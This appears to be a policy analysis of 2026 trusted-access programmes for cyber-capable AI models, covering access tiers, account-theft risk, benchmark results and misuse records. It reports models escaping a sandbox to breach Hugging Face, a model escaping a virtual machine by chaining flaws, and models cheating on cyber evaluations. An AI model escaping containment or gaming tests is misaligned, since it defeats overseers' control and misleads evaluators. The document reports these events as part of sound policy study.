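The second part of OpenAI's answer was that it would automate its checks over time. Automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, and it leaves less room for favoritism. But the decisions are still central, because OpenAI writes the rules. Applicants can't judge whether a rule is objective unless OpenAI publishes it, and OpenAI mostly hadn't published the rules for the higher tiers.

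OpenAI's argument fits its basic tier fairly well, since access there depended largely on an identity check, but it fits the top tier badly. By August, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was describing the policy in terms Anthropic might have used, writing in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities "only to trusted defenders".

### More accounts, more ways in

The main objection to wide access is that somebody will steal, sell or abuse an approved account, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of this in a year, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one such case is about 5%. With 5,000, it is over 99%, and the expected number is five. The rate is invented, but at any fixed rate the chance rises with the number of accounts.

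A short list of organizations can look safer than it is, since one large partner may give hundreds of employees access. The harm from misuse also depends on what each account unlocks and how soon the company notices. The best defense of OpenAI's tiers is therefore that they give many people a little extra access and only a few the most dangerous tools.

OpenAI's plan to reach small hospitals and water utilities through managed security providers has a similar weakness. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* noted that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto the providers. It cited a report by the security company Guardz that found attackers were already heavily abusing the remote-management tools such providers use. An intruder who compromised one provider could gain access to the model and a route into many clients' systems.

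### Who a short list leaves out

Limiting access to a few users harms some of those left out. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations", which run important systems but have long spent too little on security. Many got by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, these organizations will lose that protection.

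Patches from the big software makers only partly protect these organizations. A Linux kernel patch won't secure a login page that a water company has left open to the internet. Someone has to examine the company's own systems, and a model available only to large technology companies won't help with that.

Access is also uneven between countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission had obtained or been offered access to one company's model or the other's, while most of the world still had no access. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access makes a developer's claims hard to check. If only partners can use Mythos, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is as dangerous as Anthropic thinks.

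The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that companies should make their best cybersecurity models widely available, while monitoring their use and responding quickly to abuse. He wrote that defenders far outnumber attackers, control the software, and can test it before release. He also thought attackers were unlikely to rely on monitored models when they could download others and strip out the safety training.

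Saxe's argument is persuasive for professional attackers, who have alternatives and good reason to avoid being watched, but weaker for careless or less skilled ones, who may use whatever is easiest. It also assumes that defenders will adopt the tools quickly, though he plausibly argues that they might because they are already losing.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether it would favor attack or defense. The effect of giving more people access to a model probably depends on what the model is good at. A tool that writes and tests patches is much safer to distribute than one that breaks into live servers.

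### Differential access

A policy proposal from 2025 had already tried to build this into a rule. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the report. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches:

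- Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities, which developers should spread widely and actively encourage defenders to adopt.
- Manage Access, for medium-risk capabilities, which developers should distribute under controls, with certain defenders first.
- Deny by Default, for the highest-risk capabilities.

Under this scheme, the two companies could agree on principle. Ordinary trusted access resembles Manage Access, while GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos Preview both started closer to the restrictive end. The remaining dispute is about how dangerous each model was, which is a question for testing. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warned of "significant misuse risks" from unrestricted access to models with the abilities of a state's hackers, but neither company was proposing unrestricted access.

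Two of the report's contributors, Ee and Kraprayoon, later wrote that neither company had a concrete strategy for helping the organizations most in need turn access into better security. They wanted governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to install them. Their example was a US program spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. One team in the program builds detailed simulations of hospital networks so that nobody has to test on the real ones.

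Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, similarly called Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber important but "limited in scope", and asked the US government to take the lead. This partly answers Matin, because somebody has to set priorities when time and skilled staff are short, and an elected government has a better claim to do it than an AI company.

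### The time argument

Both companies also hoped that limiting access would give defenders time to repair the worst flaws before open-weight models could do what Mythos or GPT-5.4-Cyber does. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot check users' identities, watch what they do or take the model back. Once such a model has these abilities, access rules can no longer keep them from attackers. Researchers call the time until then an adaptation buffer.

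Estimates of its length vary, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026 | Open-weight models have trailed the best models by about eight months |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Many other AI companies will have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months |
| Brockman, August 2026 | Open-weight models with cyber capabilities are "only a few months" behind |

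*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that most assessments expect China to match the new models within slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Eight months after the April announcements is December 2026, so defenders who joined late in the year may have had very little lead left.

The argument fails if repairs take longer than the lead lasts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that models could find flaws so quickly that the bottleneck was already verifying, disclosing and patching them. Hospitals can't install every update the day it comes out, because a faulty one can disrupt their work, as a CrowdStrike update did at airports around the world in 2024. If finding and fixing a flaw takes three months and a hospital needs six more to install the patch, an eight-month lead is too short. In the meantime,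 the published patch may even help attackers by showing them where to look.

The case for restricting access is also weaker if attackers can succeed without the best models. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that "even capable mid-tier systems" could give attackers a meaningful advantage, Help Net Security reported. If she is right, withholding the best models protects people less than it seems to, and some of the lead has already gone. Theft could shorten that lead further, as could distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

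Defenders may also waste the time. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argued that finding and patching bugs matters more than tiering access to the leading tools. That seems right about what protects people, though defenders may need the tools to patch fast enough.

A short window is a reason to give more people access quickly, but each extra account makes a leak more likely. For a model with dangerous new abilities, the most defensible approach is probably to start with the makers of widely shared software and expand within weeks. Both companies more or less said they were doing this. They differed over how quickly they could expand, and neither could show in April that its safeguards would work.

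### From access to obligations

On 27 August, OpenAI and Anthropic, together with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies, warned that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asked governments to expand trusted access programs faster, especially for companies that supply critical infrastructure. It also asked AI companies for funding, training and hands-on help. OpenAI repeated the warning about time more bluntly in the title of a September technical guide, *The defender’s window is closing*.

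OpenAI's policy blueprint of 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the defenders' advantage as "meaningful but potentially temporary" and again calls for giving them advanced AI. OpenAI also wanted governments to require AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It called for action on old problems too, such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

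OpenAI drew partly on its own failure. In July, models it was running with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities broke into Hugging Face. Checking customers would not have prevented this. In April, OpenAI had argued that risk depends on the model, the user and the use. After July, it also had to consider what a model might do without being asked.

In the blueprint, OpenAI also promised proposals for "pacing the frontier", meaning joint action by AI companies and governments so that safety keeps up with new abilities. This could weaken the time argument, because defenders would lose their lead sooner if the leading companies slowed down and the developers of open-weight models did not. OpenAI's idea includes international collaboration, which would help if those developers took part.

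### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic widened its program in stages. On 2 June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic thus came close to conceding OpenAI's practical point, since nobody can hand-pick that many users. It waited because, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards.

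According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic then paused the rollout after a US federal decision barred foreign nationals from using the models. The government could presumably impose the same kind of restriction on a company that verifies its users instead of choosing them.

By 21 August, 11 days after OpenAI expanded its own partner program, Anthropic was expanding access again. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that the greatest danger comes from letting a user steer the model directly. For example, customers of a security product could safely receive a suggested patch if they couldn't ask the underlying model for an exploit.

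The largest change came on 6 October. Until then, the Cyber Verification Program had offered one level of access, on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
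| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Offensive testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members were to move into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. The limits on users and the rules on API keys are a direct response to the problem of too many accounts. Companies must replace API keys at least every seven days in the Defense tier and turn them off in the other two. From 15 December, the Defense tier will not allow API keys either.

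Anthropic also published the evidence it accepts. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion". But applicants can see what to prepare, and those who are rejected can try again after seven days. These published requirements are closer to the "clear, objective criteria" OpenAI promised in April than anything OpenAI had published for its Red tier.

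By late November, independent researchers could apply to Anthropic for fewer blocks on defensive work with Claude Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI offered them GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard safeguards.

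## Did it help defenders, and was it misused?

To judge whether Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) worked, an outsider would want to know how many flaws defenders fixed because of the extra access, how often the safeguards still wrongly stopped them, and how often people abused approved accounts. OpenAI has published large totals for fixed flaws, but they come from a code-scanning product, not TAC. Its published refusal results come from its own test prompts, which may not resemble members' daily work. It doesn't appear to have published anything on abuse of approved accounts.

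### The Codex Security totals

In its April post announcing the expansion, OpenAI wrote that its code scanner, Codex Security, had "contributed to" fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. It is unclear how many of those fixes, if any, came from the program, because OpenAI did not say whether any Codex Security users belonged to TAC. OpenAI had been testing the scanner privately for about six months by then. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out on the day of the announcement, so it can have contributed little to the total.

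"Contributed to" is also vague. It could mean that the scanner found the flaw, wrote the fix, or confirmed something a person had already noticed.

OpenAI released other totals before and after April. The March figures below come from VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*, and the June figures come from OpenAI.

| When | What OpenAI counted | Total |
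|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Critical and high-severity findings from 30 days of test scans | 11,353 |
| April 2026 | Critical and high-severity vulnerabilities fixed with the scanner's help | Over 3,000 |
| June 2026 | Findings that human reviewers marked as fixed, severity not given | Over 70,000 |
| June 2026 | Findings that the system judged to be fixed, severity not given | Over 500,000 |

The rise from 3,000 to 500,000 in two months may partly reflect a change in what was counted, because the April figure left out less serious flaws and the June figures may include them. OpenAI did not explain how the system identifies a finding as fixed. If it only checks whether the suspicious code is gone, it would also count code that developers deleted for other reasons. The June figure of 70,000 is more reliable because people checked those findings, but they may have marked flaws as fixed without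 testing the repairs.

By June the scanner had covered more than 30,000 codebases, and 70,000 repairs would be useful even if most were minor. That is decent evidence that AI scanning helps developers, but it doesn't show how much TAC added. Measuring that would require comparing similar teams with and without trusted access, or the same team before and after approval, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

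### More capable or more willing?

A model can score higher than its predecessor because it refuses fewer tasks, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that it is more capable. Suppose a tester asks two models for 100 exploits each. The first attempts 50 and gets 30 right, while the second attempts all 100 and gets 60 right. Both succeed in 60% of their attempts, but an approved tester would rightly prefer the second because it produces twice as many working exploits.

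OpenAI said that the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, the May preview, was mainly more willing, and warned that it might not beat GPT-5.5 on every test. For the June update, OpenAI trained the model to be more capable as well, and published these scores:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.5 | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into exploits that run unauthorized code | 25.95% | 39.5% |
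| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber's biggest lead over GPT-5.5 was on ExploitGym, where it scored about 1.5 times as high. Refusals probably affected scores most there, because OpenAI trains its general models to be cautious about writing exploits. OpenAI did not report how many tasks GPT-5.5 declined, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the lead came from greater skill rather than fewer refusals.

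The gap on CyberGym was much smaller. The Decoder listed GPT-5.4 at 79.0% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, so all four models scored within seven points of each other. A defender who mostly needed to reproduce known flaws would have gained little from the specialized model, which fits OpenAI's advice that most teams should start with GPT-5.5.

No test scores for GPT-5.4-Cyber, the main new model in the April expansion, appear to be public. The closest substitute is Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which covers the general model. Irregular found that model strong on individual tasks and able to finish some multi-stage attack scenarios, but weaker on long ones that required it to keep its reasoning consistent. These results don't measure how much more often the Cyber variant cooperated, or whether its extra training made it better at reverse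 engineering.

Scores like these may also be too high. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model can pass a test by finding the answer in the test environment instead of solving the task. OpenAI described isolated environments and strict monitoring for its August runs of ExploitGym, but described neither with the June scores.

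### Answering 95% of sensitive requests

The clearest evidence on refusals comes from August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested its models on its own set of requests about bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine, chaining exploits and similar work. It reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered almost none, with or without Daybreak Blue.

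OpenAI said the increase addressed complaints from security researchers that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests. So for about three months, OpenAI's most permissive model was still refusing requests from people OpenAI had approved to use it.

The test measures only whether the model answers, so it doesn't show whether the answers work. It also can't show how many of the earlier refusals were wrongful, because that depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. A model that answered every request, including those from attackers, would score 100%. OpenAI could better estimate wrongful refusals by having reviewers judge which requests were legitimate in a sample its models refused from approved members. It does not appear to have published anything like that.

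The new model's results on tests of skill were mixed. It beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, and it beat Sol on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse than Sol on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to shorter and less detailed reports. The Next Web concluded that the new model was better at the narrow offensive task but "not uniformly better at the job around it". The weaker reports are a drawback for defenders, because whoever repairs the flaw works from the report.

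On ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits for Chrome, Sol with Blue did best when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. It did so even though the same model with the same access answered only 2% of the sensitive requests. The most likely explanation is that refusals depend heavily on context. In ExploitBench the model works on a known flaw inside a prepared environment, whereas a bare request for a tool that steals browser cookies includes no sign that the work is authorized. If so, Blue members can probably do more than the 2% figure suggests, at least when they set up the task carefully.

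### What participants found

The fullest public record comes from Trail of Bits, a security firm that received some of OpenAI's API credits. In June, it and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, which pairs Trail of Bits engineers with the maintainers of open-source software. The engineers used Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was then the most permissive level of access.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) covers the first week, in which the team worked on 19 projects, filed 51 issues and submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Maintainers had already merged 37 of those changes, some of which didn't repair vulnerabilities but added tests, scanning tools or features the maintainers had wanted for a while. Trail of Bits thought its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes".

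One job from that week gives a sense of the time saved. The engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in zlib, a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. Instead of reading the source code, the model built a fuzzing lab with several versions of the program, starting inputs taken from existing tests, and ways to feed malformed data into about a dozen parts of the code. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) estimates that one of the firm's specialists would have needed two to three weeks. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives somewhat higher figures for the same lab, with "dozens" of entry points and "at least several weeks" of human work. Both time estimates are expert guesses, since nobody built the lab by hand to check.

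The project has since grown. In October, OpenAI's Daybreak page listed 858 issues and 143 accepted patches in 41 projects. By November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of the issues (23%), engineers had written patches for another 207, and 1,376 still had none.

The backlog fits what both companies said in June, that finding bugs had become the easy part. Trail of Bits wrote that models rate everything as critical unless given guidance. OpenAI acknowledged that models produce many false positives, so an engineer checked every security issue before a maintainer saw it. When maintainers had time, they could fix bugs quickly. The team behind aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the reports.

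The maintainers' comments that Trail of Bits chose to publish were enthusiastic, though several praised its engineers at least as much as the model. One maintainer wrote that the project had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had had a security audit the year before and that countless people had since scanned with AI. These results came from skilled people with a permissive model and time set aside for the work. Nobody has published what the same engineers would have found with GPT-5.5 and ordinary trusted access, so how much the extra permissiveness contributed is unknown.

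Other cases involve different models and levels of access, and OpenAI's own staff did much of the work:

| Who did the work | Model | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive level | Issues and patches across open-source projects |
| Calif | Codex, model not named | Not stated | Several FreeBSD flaws that give an ordinary user full control |
| SpecterOps | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Early customer access | Finished research on which earlier models had stalled |
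| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Internal | 24 exploits that raise a user's privileges in Linux |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Internal safety tests | A Firefox flaw |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Internal | Two linked flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine |

Calif, another recipient of credits, used working exploits to confirm its findings in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run. OpenAI did not say which model Calif had used inside Codex or whether it had trusted access for this work, so it is unclear whether TAC contributed.

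SpecterOps, one of the 17 companies OpenAI named in April, is a clearer case. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. He also said fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI published his comments in its launch post without details that would let anyone check them.

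The best-documented result for GPT-5.6-Cyber is its discovery of two flaws in Chrome. The first was in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a program used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The second flaw let an attacker escape V8's protective barrier. OpenAI's researchers confirmed both flaws and reported them to Google, which fixed the first as CVE-2026-15903, rated high severity. The fix protects anyone who updates Chrome, but the researchers worked at OpenAI and did not have to apply to the program.

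The Firefox flaw may have mattered most in practice. GPT-5.5 found it during OpenAI's safety tests, and Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. OpenAI reported that the fix led five of the six registered Firefox entrants to withdraw. Presumably they had been relying on the same flaw, in which case skilled outsiders already knew about it and could have used it. But GPT-5.5 is the general model, so the discovery is weak evidence that a specialized one is needed.

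Trail of Bits also asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use to contain AI agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. The software's makers can fix those flaws once they know about them, but the escapes also suggest that the isolated environments OpenAI had advised other members to use for security work may not contain the model.

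### What the government institutes published

Neither AISI nor its US counterpart, CAISI, seems to have published a report on GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI gave them in April. They may have sent their findings to OpenAI privately, as institutes often do when they test a model before or around its release.

AISI evaluated a related model, the general GPT-5.5, and called it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. AISI has also reported ways around the safeguards on leading AI models.

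AISI measures the length of tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in February the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. These gains make an approved account more useful to both honest testers and thieves.

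OpenAI says CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release, but no results from those tests appear to be public either. CAISI has published other assessments, including one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

### The record of misuse

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of anyone misusing, reselling or stealing an approved TAC account. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many members it has warned, suspended or banned. In July, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own models carried it out during testing, so it was not a misuse of a TAC account.

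OpenAI removed access from the accounts affected by its verification fault, but did not accuse those members of wrongdoing. This is the closest known action to enforcement.

OpenAI does publicize other kinds of abuse. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for an influence operation and to automate the operation's logins. A recent post on its *Security* news page is about a coordinated campaign to copy OpenAI's models. Since the company can investigate accounts and describe what they did, it could presumably do the same for approved cyber accounts.

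The lack of reported misuse is slightly reassuring. The program has thousands of members, and a large attack traced to a trusted account would probably have become news. Smaller abuses could easily stay hidden. A company that suffers a break-in can see what the intruder did on its network, but usually not which AI model the intruder used. OpenAI can see the requests, but an intruder's may look just like those of a hired security tester. If OpenAI caught someone, it would have commercial reasons not to disclose it, and perhaps legal ones during a police investigation.

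Thieves want AI accounts in general. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen session tokens, the small files that keep a user signed in, along with software that checks whether they still work. Someone who copies a token can use the account without the password or the physical key until the token expires. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the subject, but it included screenshots from the forums. Gizmodo reported that sellers on Telegram offer discounted access to ChatGPT and other services. An approved cyber account would be worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, but neither source shows that anyone has sold one.

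OpenAI's terms for government access allow only defensive work and forbid offensive operations. An intelligence agency that used the models to break into a foreign network would therefore be misusing them, even if its own country's law allowed the operation, and it would be unlikely to disclose it.

A count of abuse cases from OpenAI would be useful only with an estimate of how many it misses. Suppose OpenAI followed 3,000 accounts for a year and found no abuse. If it were certain to notice every case, the true rate would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If it noticed only one case in five, that upper limit would rise to about 0.5%, or 15 accounts. OpenAI measured the recall of its February monitor on test material, so it could make a similar estimate for approved members.

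Even a very low rate of misuse might partly mean that attackers were using other models. In July, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.
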